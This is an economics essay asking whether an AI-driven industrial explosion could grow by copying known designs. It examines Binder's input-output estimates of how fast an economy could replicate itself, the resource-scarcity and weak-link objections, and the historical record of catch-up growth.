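# Would an AI-driven industrial explosion mostly copy known designs?

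## The claim that growth by copying could be fast

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, self-sustaining growth in physical production. It would begin once AI and robots could build more robots, factories and power plants without human labour. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, while others think the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*).

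The case for fast growth starts from the fact that factories can make robots but not human workers. If robots do all the work, an economy can put its output back into making more workers, together with the mines, mills and power stations for them to run. It can do this by replication, meaning building more copies of machines and plants whose designs already work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the starkest version of this claim in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and no other new technology. He calculates that physical output could then double roughly every year.

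### Why invention normally sets the pace

Economists usually expect slower growth. If every machinist in a rich country got a second lathe, output would rise a little. A third lathe would add less, because nobody would be free to run it. An economy that already uses the best known methods needs new ones to raise output per worker, and economists call this frontier growth. A poorer economy can also adopt methods already used in richer ones, which is called catch-up growth. The potential for catch-up growth can be very large. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

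Frontier growth has been slow and steady. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy points out that US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, the chemical industry and the computer. A passage in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

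Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explains how growth came to depend so heavily on ideas. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output led to a larger population, and so to more workers. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families in richer countries, broke that link in the late nineteenth century. Capital and technology could still build up, but the workforce no longer grew in step with output. Robots would restore the link and let the workforce grow much faster than human reproduction allows.

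### Where the idea came from

The economist Robin Hanson set out an early formal version of this claim in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He took a standard growth model and let machines do human jobs, so that the machine workforce could grow as fast as the demand for labour. With cautious numbers, annual growth in world output in the model rose from 4.3%, which doubles output every 16 years, to 45%, which doubles it every 18 months.

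But that result comes from ever-cheaper computers doing a larger share of the work, not from copying. Hanson assumed that doubling every input would less than double output, and that computer prices would keep halving every two years. If computer prices stay constant in his formula, steady growth after the transition is about 4.3%, the same as before it.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, extended the argument from computers to factories in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, could make a billion human-sized robots annually if it produced the same mass of robots instead. (At 1.5 tonnes per car, that is about 90 kilograms per robot, a reasonable weight for that size.) He also estimated that a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take less than a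 year to produce its own equivalent at first, and later a matter of months.

Shulman thought that growing that fast could raise capital costs tenfold. A firm today might spread the price of a factory over ten years of production, but in an economy that doubles every year, it would have to earn most of that back in the first year. He expected cheaper robots, larger production runs and incremental design improvements to make up the difference. He therefore assumed robotics as engineers now understand it, but allowed for designs to improve.

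A few months later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered a version without technical progress in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They found that growth could still exceed 30% a year, provided that an AI able to replace a worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved at least a fifth of its output. This result rests on what economists call the replication argument: doubling every input makes it possible to set up a second, identical set of plants, so output should double too.

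Much of the later dispute can be expressed with one equation from Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, Y = AK^β, where Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of everything that investment can build, including robots and AI. If β equals 1, doubling capital doubles output, and copying can go on indefinitely. If β is below 1, perhaps because land and rich ore do not double along with the machines, each round of copying yields proportionally less. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth can still accelerate with β as low as 0.68, but only because research keeps raising A, so that growth depends on new inventions.

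The name "industrial explosion" came in May 2025, when Davidson and Rose Hadshar published Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They stressed that a single robot probably could not copy itself. The copying would take a whole set of factories, some making parts for the machines that make parts for other machines. They tentatively estimated that the robot population would take around a year to double the first time. If technology did not change, the growth rate would then stay constant, they wrote, setting aside resource limits "for simplicity". But they expected technology to improve before long, and estimated that the number of robots would double between one and five times before cheaper robots doubled the growth rate.

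Binder removed the improvements to see what copying could do alone. He writes that new ideas may well be getting harder to find, but his calculation uses none. The large exception is the research needed to create AI and robotic workers. In the discussion under his longer study, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he says that he takes this research as already done. He holds technology fixed to get a cautious estimate, but he expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions to transform production.

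### The objection, step by step

The case against growth by copying has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An industrial explosion would raise physical output by orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.
2. Existing designs stop working at that scale, because ores get poorer, some metals run short and energy sources have to change.
3. To keep growing, the economy would therefore need designs that nobody has yet invented.
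4. Invention is slow.

So copying would carry an industrial explosion only part of the way, after which growth would fall back to the pace of invention.

The premise about scale comes from supporters of the idea. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries that cheap production might make affordable. Shulman describes a robot industry ten times the size of the present car industry, making ten billion humanoids a year. The main doubt in print concerns demand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that production with no final human consumer would pile up unsold and destroy profits. Binder replies that competing companies and countries would reinvest most of what they made. Judging whether output could climb that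 far depends on how fast an economy can copy itself, what the history of catching up shows, and whether there are robots and factories ready to copy.

The historian Ian Morris is the writer most closely associated with the premise that existing designs fail at scale. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, he said that you cannot take today's economy and "pump it up with a bike pump" until it is thirty times bigger, because the world has too few of the resources it now uses. Morris was answering a question about a century of ordinary growth at 3.5% a year. A few weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation cited his remark against forecasts of AI-driven growth. The remark applies better to an industrial explosion than to ordinary growth, because better software or medicine can raise GDP without using much more metal, while building more machinery requires more metal. But Morris gave no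 figures for any resource. Binder does, and concludes that only oil would truly run short. Ores, minor metals and power sources are where their disagreement can be tested.

A shortage calls for a new design only where no working substitute exists. Aluminium already carries current in most overhead power lines, so more expensive copper would push builders towards a metal they know how to use. In *The Great Inflection*, Besiroglu sets three tests for the claim that a resource will hold growth back: the resource must be vital, it must be extremely hard to replace even with much better technology, and its supply must resist a tenfold increase despite great effort. These tests are sensible for judging whether growth would stop, but they do not settle whether copying would be enough, because a metal that advanced technology could replace fails the second test even if replacing it requires an invention.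 The way industries have coped with past shortages is better evidence for that question.

Critics focus mostly on how slow invention is. The Foundation for American Innovation treats technology as the binding limit on long-run growth. It cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth in output per person steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones add in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve, even if everything else improves quickly.

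If invention required only researchers, an AI research workforce that doubled every year would more than offset a 13-year halving. Clancy replies in *The Great Inflection* that research also takes time in the physical world, since engineers have to build and launch a rocket, and sometimes see it explode, before they can design the next one. Besiroglu suggests launching tens or hundreds of designs at once and replacing some of the tests with simulations. Clancy finds this speculative, and there is little evidence so far to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a given kind of AI would need to develop a particular physical technology. Invention has generally been slow in the past, but we can only guess whether it would be slow or fast in an economy with billions of artificial researchers.

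### One doubling or ten

Today's output would have to double about 3.3 times to grow tenfold, 6.6 times to grow a hundredfold and 10 times to grow a thousandfold. The table shows how long each would take at three speeds. The last speed, 3.5% a year, is the figure that Rob Wiblin, Morris's interviewer on 80,000 Hours, uses as the world's medium-term average.

| Output compared with today | Doublings | Years, doubling every year | Years, doubling every two years | Years at 3.5% growth |
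|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 times | 2.3 | 2 | 5 | 47 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 3 | 7 | 67 |
| 30 times | 4.9 | 5 | 10 | 99 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 7 | 13 | 134 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 20 | 201 |

These times apply once growth has reached full speed. Binder allows several years for the first doubling of overall production, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

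How much a limit matters depends heavily on where in the table it falls. If copying failed after one doubling, it would have added only a second economy the size of today's, well short of what it would take to give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. Ten doublings would provide far more than that standard requires. The limits people have proposed so far fall early. Binder's own study, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, finds that building a fivefold economy by today's methods would take more oil than remains to be recovered, and that estimates for copper become unreliable near tenfold. One commenter on the study suspects that advanced chip production might become the obstacle "after the 4th doubling", when output would be sixteen times today's.

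Small errors in estimates of the limit on output hardly change how many times the economy can double before reaching it. If the limit is twice as high as expected, the economy can double only one more time. An estimate has to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the total by six or seven doublings.

By the same arithmetic, faster growth leaves less time for invention. Suppose some material will run out once output has grown tenfold. At the world's usual growth rate, engineers would have 67 years to find a replacement and build the plants to make it. If the economy doubled every year, they would have a little over three years, plus any time added by the slow start.

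## How fast an economy could copy itself with today's methods

The speed at which an economy can copy itself determines whether engineers would have three years or thirty to replace a scarce material. The most detailed estimates of that speed come from input-output tables, which record what each industry in a country buys from every other industry. One entry might give the amount of electricity that aluminium smelters buy. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

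Most growth models combine all equipment into a single quantity called capital. Input-output tables list cranes and lathes separately, so economists can check whether an economy would make enough of both to build more of them.

### From purchases to a growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady growth an economy can reach with fixed methods if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, and a plainer name is the maximum self-copying rate. The calculation starts from a balance. If people consume nothing, an industry's output has three uses: other industries use it up as materials or power, it replaces equipment that has worn out, or it becomes new equipment. In symbols:

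(I − A − D)x = gKx

- x is a list of how much each industry produces in a year.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is simply total output.
- A gives the goods each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the ore and coal in a tonne of steel.
- D gives the goods each industry needs every year to replace worn-out equipment, per unit of output.
- K gives the stock of equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output.
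- g is the growth rate.

The left side is the output that remains after subtracting materials and wear. The right side is the new equipment that all industries need to grow at rate g. Only one mix of industries achieves the highest g, and an economy that keeps to this mix grows at that rate with nothing left over.

Suppose a toy economy produces only machines, and needs 1.25 machines for every machine it makes in a year. With 1,250 machines, it would make 1,000 a year. If 10% of the machines wear out annually, 125 of the new ones are replacements. The other 875 equal 70% of the stock, so the annual growth rate is g = 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.70. New machines start making others as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds during the year and the stock reaches about 2,500 after twelve months. The doubling time is 0.69/g years, which is almost exactly one year in this example.

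The figure of 1.25 can cover a whole supply chain. Suppose each machine contains 0.3 tonnes of steel. The machine works need 0.8 machines for every machine they make in a year, and the steel mills need 1.5 machines for every tonne they make in a year. Making one machine a year then requires 0.8 machines in the works and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 in the mills, or 1.25 in all. An economy that starts with too many steel mills will leave some of them idle until the machine works catch up. If poorer ore doubled the number of machines a mill needed, the total would rise to 1.7 and the growth rate would fall to 0.49. An input-output calculation extends this sum to hundreds of industries.

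Growth theory has a simpler version with one kind of capital. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can fully replace workers. Growth then depends mainly on "how many machines a machine can build per year", which is 0.8 in the toy economy. The growth rate is that number times the share of output saved, minus wear. If the toy economy saved half its output, it would grow at 0.30 a year and double in 2.3 years.

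Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if machines never improved. If machines did improve, so that each could build more machines a year, growth would keep accelerating. But their theory does not specify how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number were 0.05, machines would wear out faster than they could copy themselves. Finding the number takes data on real factories.

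### Binder's estimate for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* provides such an estimate. Binder used the 2017 US tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 398 sectors. He took figures for the equipment and buildings each industry needs from other government accounts, then added the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on. These additions raised the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

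Binder then replaced the workers with machines and calculated the cost. In his main case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, covering the hours of about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker, manual or not, also requires computing. He assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the work of about 130 people. That figure depends on how much computing power is needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

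The table gives the maximum annual growth rate as each cost is added. The columns differ in how long plants run. Under wartime-style running, factories operate day and night but still stop for maintenance.

| Costs included so far | Today's hours | Wartime-style running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment, with free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
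| Twice as much capital for mines and wells | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder's main range is 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling every nine to fourteen months. Both ends assume that robots run plants for many more hours than people do now. At today's hours, with the same costs, the economy would double in about a year and a half. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 to 3 years. The main range is close to Forethought's estimated doubling time of about a year.

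In an economy growing this fast, construction and machinery would make up about 37% of output, compared with 6% now. Robot makers and data centres together would account for only about 2%, so paying for robots and computing barely changes the growth rate in the table.

This conclusion is sensitive to the price of robots and chips. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not affect growth significantly. But in his longer study, a tenfold increase at wartime-style hours cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to a year and a half. That would still be very fast growth by historical standards. However, the uncertainty about how much computing it takes to replace a worker is much larger than tenfold, and Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase in cost could slow growth strongly. He expects any such slowdown to be short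 because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

The adjustment for mines and wells also looks too small. Binder intends it to include the cost of replacing fossil fuels with cleaner power, but when he models an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries, growth at wartime-style hours is 0.45 a year before any building delays. With nuclear power it is 0.50, while the table has 0.70 at the same stage. If the economy gave up fossil fuels, a doubling time of nearly two years would summarize his results better than one year.

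Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), using coarser tables with 45 sectors. He excluded Ireland, because multinational companies' accounting inflates its measured output, and the United Kingdom, because its capital data look unreliable. Annual growth rates for the other 16 range from 0.39 in Germany, where the economy would double in 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, where it would double in 1.0. The average is 0.54, the same as for the US in those tables. The American figures therefore do not result from quirks of American accounting, although a mistake in the method would affect every country. Binder could not find reliable data for China, the largest manufacturer, but he expects it would grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour and less equipment.

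### Getting up to speed

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool plants. Binder therefore modelled the transition with a simpler table of 71 sectors. He held household consumption at its present level and searched for the investment plan that would expand industry fastest. A planner who looks far enough ahead should build up machinery, metals and construction first, whatever goods are wanted in the end.

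He uses energy production to track the economy's size because every industry needs energy. Energy production is also slow to expand, since power plants require a lot of capital and the energy industry is already large. If plants ran around the clock and new ones started working immediately, energy output would double in 2.4 years. With more realistic delays and saving, doubling takes roughly four to five years. In one typical case, where the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

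If later doublings also took about 2.3 years, energy output would reach ten times its present level nine or ten years after full automation, compared with about three years if it doubled every year. Engineers would have much longer to solve any problem that appeared at tenfold output.

Starting small would not add much delay either. In a rough version of the model, if investors put 13% of national income into a self-copying industrial sector each year, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years. A sector that starts at a hundredth of the size needs fewer than seven extra doublings to catch up, and continued outside investment can shorten the time this takes.

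These timings assume that robots able to do every job exist on the first day, and that investors start buying them at once. Binder notes that early investors might hesitate and the first automated building projects could go slowly. But companies may have shifted much of their investment towards automation by the time such robots exist, which would shorten the transition.

### Old designs could grow faster than new ones

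Running the calculation on older tables shows that, with free labour, the maximum self-copying rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades manufacturers replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed for each unit of output. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. The newer mill is the better buy when wages are high, but the older one may be better if robot labour is nearly free, because it ties up less capital per tonne of steel.

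He tested this by allowing production methods from several periods. Of the 398 sectors, he found 97 whose products were similar enough to compare with at least some of the older tables. For each of these, a computer program chose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Robots and computers were always made with 2017 methods, since earlier economies lacked the know-how to make them.

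Using older methods for the goods that are easiest to compare, such as those measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removing offices, driver's cabs and other provisions for human workers raises the growth rate to 1.12 a year, a doubling about every seven months. If older methods are also available for goods that are harder to compare, and companies run their plants better and build cheaper, less durable equipment, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84. Binder's central estimate, which combines all his adjustments, is between 1 and 2.

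The lower figure is better evidence about copying, because the top figure is based on cheaper, less durable equipment that would often need a new design. Anthropic's AI model Claude guessed how far engineers could go in making such equipment, without measurements to support the guesses. The comparisons are also awkward because an aluminium smelter from 1972 is counted with everything smelters bought that year, including legal services. And Binder did not recalculate the cost of poorer ores and scarcer fuels for this mix of old and new methods, which would use different amounts of ore and fuel.

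Still, known designs include old ones, so engineers could choose from more designs than those used in modern factories. If a modern process needed a scarce material, they might find an older process that didn't. Reviving an old plant would be harder than copying one that still runs, though, because engineers would have to recover the drawings, re-create the suppliers and adapt robots to machines that people once operated by hand.

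### Recipes, scale and dollars

The balance equation gives each industry one fixed recipe, so a cable maker in the model could not switch to aluminium if copper became scarce. Because real companies can switch, fixed recipes should make the estimate too low. The gain from older methods shows how much a wider choice of recipes might add.

Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, estimated how easily industries can change their recipes by fitting a growth model to long-run price trends. The inputs to intermediate goods, such as materials and parts, are complements. When one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, companies cut back on it too little to stop their spending on it from rising. The inputs to investment goods, such as equipment and buildings, are easier to swap. Fixed recipes are therefore a better approximation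 for materials than for machinery. But the study compares only two broad categories of input, goods and services, so we can infer little from it about whether a magnet maker can do without a particular metal.

Like the replication argument, the calculation assumes that doubling every input doubles output. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that with full automation, doubling inputs could more than double output, because a larger economy produces more innovation, which raises productivity everywhere. Each round of growth would then be faster than the last. Binder leaves this effect out because it depends on new technology.

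Natural resources, by contrast, limit growth. Trammell and Korinek study a case where a fixed resource, which they call land, earns 5% of income and machines can partly make up for its scarcity. This corresponds to a β of 0.95 in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. Growth by copying then slows down, and in the very long run growth depends on technology. Each 1% of technical progress a year supports 20% annual growth in output.

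However, the slowdown takes a long time to matter. If land had the same 5% share in the toy economy, the growth rate would fall from 0.70 a year to 0.61 with ten times as many machines, 0.54 with a hundred times as many, and 0.47 with a thousand times as many. The economy would then have doubled about ten times, and would still be doubling in about a year and a half.

That calculation assumes that more machines can always make up for less land. If each unit of output required a fixed amount of some resource whose supply could not grow, output would eventually stop rising no matter how many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek do not expect such a limit soon. They point out that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Both figures describe resources as a whole,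 so they are weaker evidence about individual metals, which can account for a tiny share of income and still be hard to replace.

The tables have a similar limitation because they record dollars instead of tonnes. Dollars give the same growth rate as tonnes only if each industry sells one product at one price. In that case, if the price of steel doubles, the value of steel output and the recorded cost of the steel in each machine both double, and the growth rate stays the same. Even 398 sectors are too few to meet that condition. The 2017 tables, for example, put gold and silver mines in the same industry as iron mines. The equipment data are coarser still, with only about 70 groups of industries, so they assign a chip plant the same amount of capital per dollar of output as the rest of electronics manufacturing.

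Binder's own comparisons suggest that the averaging has little effect on the overall growth rate. For the US with free labour, the maximum rate rises slightly as detail is added, from 0.54 a year with 45 sectors to 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. But no table of this kind would show that a cheap but essential material was about to run out. If a metal accounts for a ten-thousandth of a motor's cost, the equation gives it only that much weight, even if the motor cannot work without it. Binder has acknowledged that a larger sector could also hide a bottleneck in chipmaking. His method is good at estimating how much machinery and construction would be needed for growth, but finding physical shortages requires separate evidence for each material.

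### If some jobs still need people

The assumption that matters most is full automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect much slower growth because of "weak links", tasks that limit output. They studied past growth in key sectors of the US economy, treating production as a set of tasks done by people or machines. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, but the tasks left to people still limit total output.

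Forecasts differ enormously, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to their views on bottlenecks. Coey reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper puts output about 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable some time after 2100.

Binder replies that production could still grow a lot if a few tasks continued to need people. If people still had to do one task in 20, all the workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. A model in Trammell and Korinek's review works the same way. Each time the share of tasks that need people halves, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task.

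In the strictest case, where every task is needed in a fixed amount, output could grow at most fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, if one task in five still needed people. One in 20 would allow 4.3 doublings, and one in 100 would allow 6.6. For output to keep doubling every year after reaching such a limit, the share of tasks that need people would have to halve every year.

Binder's reply also assumes that the released workers can do the remaining jobs. Former drivers and shop assistants could probably learn to load parts or clean a building site within weeks. But if the remaining job were repairing a chipmaking machine, only a few people would have the skills, and training others could take years. Trammell and Korinek note that scarce skills can hold back output just as scarce land can. The number of tasks left for humans may matter less than how many people can do them.

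The two sides are also measuring somewhat different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast the output of the whole economy, much of which is services. Binder is concerned with physical production, which does not depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. Trammell and Korinek confirm that, in theory, the stock of machines can grow quickly while consumer services still depend on people, if machines can replace workers in making machines. A forecast of slow GDP growth therefore does not rule out a fast expansion of mines, factories and power plants. The two would be much harder to reconcile if the weak links were in the mines and factories themselves.

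An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is fair because the calculation assumes full automation, so its growth rates would be the same whether the chance of full automation in the next 20 years was 90% or 1%. Binder argues that forecasts of slow growth also make an assumption, that full automation will not happen, and that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

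## Why countries that copy can outgrow countries that invent

No economy has yet run without workers, so Binder's growth rates have no direct precedent, but some countries have grown quickly by copying. Japan, South Korea and China each had periods when output doubled in about seven years, largely with methods that richer countries had already developed. No large economy has ever doubled its output in a year, and these examples don't show whether automated factories would grow as these countries did.

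Economists have argued for more than a century that being behind can help a country grow. They call this the advantage of backwardness, where "backward" means only that a country's production methods are less productive than the best used elsewhere.

### Arriving late

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, argued in *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915) that a country that copies can outgrow one that invents. Britain had developed machine industry by slow trial and error, and Germany adopted the results within a few decades. Germany also avoided a disadvantage of industrializing first. British railways had built their tracks, sidings and terminals for small goods wagons, so a company that wanted larger wagons would have had to replace much of that infrastructure too. A country that built its railways later could plan for large wagons from the start.

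The economic historian Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that Marx was only half right to say that industrial countries show less developed ones their own future. Germany did follow Britain's path, but countries that started late industrialised differently, and often at a different speed. According to Fishlow's (2003) summary of the theory in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, the more backward a latecomer is, the more it relies on borrowed modern technology and favours large plants, heavy use of machinery, and producer goods over consumer goods. Ironmaking followed this pattern. German blast furnaces soon surpassed British ones, and by the early twentieth century those of southern Russia, a still poorer region, were overtaking Germany's.

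*Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (Abramovitz, 1986) explains the advantage by how old the designs of a country's equipment are. Suppose the best available machines improve by 2% a year. When a factory in the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine, it gains 20 years of progress, and the new machine is about 1.5 times as productive. A factory in a poorer country may also have a 20-year-old machine, but its design was already 30 years out of date when the factory bought it. Replacing it gains 50 years of progress, and the new machine is about 2.7 times as productive.

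High returns on new equipment also encourage companies to invest more. Many poor countries have more people in farming and small-scale trade than those sectors need, so output rises when some of them move to factories. But the main advantage, copying better technology, shrinks as a country catches up. Once a factory has the best available machine, replacing it later adds only the improvements made in the meantime.

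### Growth and the size of the gap

Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps had put a similar idea into an equation in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). In their model, a country each year closes a fraction of the gap between its own methods and the best methods known. The fraction is larger where people have more education, because educated managers and workers adopt new methods sooner.

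Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reached a related result in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1997) by looking at costs. Copying is cheaper than inventing, but it becomes more expensive as a country runs out of ideas that are easy to copy. Growth in the copying country is then roughly

g = f + μ × ln(s\*/s)

- g is the yearly growth of the country's output per person.
- f is growth at the frontier, about 2% a year.
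- s is the country's output per person as a share of the frontier's.
- s\* is the share at which the country would eventually settle, given its schools, institutions and policies.
- μ is the speed of catching up.
- ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each doubling of the share count equally.

If a country starts at 20% of the frontier and could eventually reach 100%, it can grow by a factor of 5 relative to the frontier. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. With μ at 5% a year, multiplying the two adds about 8 percentage points to growth, which brings the country's initial growth rate to 10% a year.

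| Output per person, as a share of the frontier | Years since the start | Yearly growth | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 10.0% | 7 years |
| 33% | 8 | 7.5% | 9 years |
| 50% | 17 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| 75% | 34 | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 90% | 55 | 2.5% | 27 years |

The climb from 20% to 50% takes 17 years, and the much shorter climb from 75% to 90% takes 20.

The formula also allows for countries that copy constantly and never catch up. If bad schools and unreliable courts held s\* at 25%, the same country would start at 3.1% growth and slow towards 2%. Once growth had slowed, it would still adopt new methods every year, but only fast enough to keep its relative position. If s\* fell below 20%, the country would fall further behind.

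### The fastest cases

Japan's output per person grew by about 9% a year during the 1960s, according to estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. South Korea's grew at a similar rate in the 1980s, and China's grew by about 10% a year in the 2000s, according to the World Bank. At 9% a year, output per person doubles in eight years, while at the long-run American rate of about 2% it takes 35. The three Asian growth rates come from the best decades of some of the most successful economies on record, so they are closer to the fastest past catch-up growth than to a typical rate.

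For several decades, Japan's growth resembled the worked example. In Maddison's estimates, its output per person was about a fifth of the American level in 1950 and about two-thirds in 1973, which implies a μ of roughly 6%. Growth then slowed to about 3% a year until 1990, much as the formula predicts. But since the early 1990s, Japan's output per person has fallen relative to America's, which fits the formula only if something lowered s\*.

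Catching up has also become faster over time. Britain took about half a century in the 1800s to raise output per person from $2,000 to $4,000 in 1990 prices, and the United States took more than forty years. South Korea did it in about ten years, starting around 1970. In *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels* (2005), Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott compared many countries and found that those reaching $2,000 after 1950 typically needed about 15 years to double it, while earlier starters needed several decades. The advantage of backwardness predicts this, since later starters had more to copy. But the comparison leaves out every country that never reached $2,000.

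Growth rates this high are also hard to measure, because they depend on the prices that statisticians use to add up different goods. According to Fishlow, Gerschenkron showed in 1951 that Soviet industrial growth looked much faster than it was because the official index used prices from 1926–27. Machinery is expensive before a country learns to mass-produce it, so old prices give the most weight to the goods whose output has grown most. The Soviet statistics were not false, and the same bias can appear in any economy that shifts rapidly towards making machines.

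### Why most poor countries stayed behind

The evidence for catching up is very strong among countries that are rich today. Abramovitz used Maddison's data on output per hour worked in 16 of them from 1870 to 1979. The lower a country started, the faster it grew, almost without exception. The rank correlation between starting level and later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean the order was exactly reversed. The spread in output per hour among the 15 countries other than the United States, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.5 to 0.15.

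But he warned that the sample was biased because it contained only countries that had succeeded in industrialising. In a 1988 comment on a similar study by William Baumol, J. Bradford De Long instead chose countries that had looked rich or promising in 1870. This added Argentina, Chile, Portugal and Spain, and most of the convergence disappeared.

Even in Abramovitz's sample, catching up was irregular. The correlation was only −0.59 for 1870 to 1913, and the average gap behind the United States grew by 39% between 1938 and 1950, mostly because of the war. Over the 109 years, the other countries on average made no net gain on the United States. He attributed this partly to the kind of technology available. The most productive new methods of the time saved labour but used a lot of capital and raw materials, and they worked best at large scale. The United States had rich land, forests and minerals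 and a large, fairly uniform market, so a European country could study the same machines and still gain less from them.

Poorer countries did worse. Mali's long decline relative to Britain is extreme, but as late as the 1990s, worldwide tests found little sign that poor countries as a group were catching up.

Poor countries have since begun to catch up. Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You repeated the tests with 25 more years of data in *Converging to Convergence* (2021). They found that the income gap between rich and poor countries was still widening by about 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995, but narrowed by about 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), by Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian, also found that poor countries have been slowly catching up since the mid-1990s. It attributes this mainly to faster growth in developing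 countries, while Kremer and his colleagues also give weight to slower growth in rich ones.

If s\* is 100% for every country, μ averages 0.7% a year. A country at 20% of the frontier would then grow only about 1.1 percentage points faster than the leaders, and would need about a century to reach 45%. Japan's μ between 1950 and 1973 was around nine times as high. Access to better methods elsewhere has therefore added only a little growth on average, and the fastest catch-ups, such as Japan's, depended on more than access.

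### What copying takes besides blueprints

Cotton mills are unusually easy to compare across countries, because in the early twentieth century British firms sold much the same spinning and weaving machines all over the world. Gregory Clark compared mills in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) and found that in 1910 one mill worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 workers in Britain, 2.3 in Germany, or nearly six in Greece, Japan, India or China. He argued that machines, managers and training could not explain the difference, and attributed it to local working culture. Other economists doubt the cultural explanation, because he reached it only by ruling out others. But the comparison is strong evidence that a copied machine can perform very differently in a new place.

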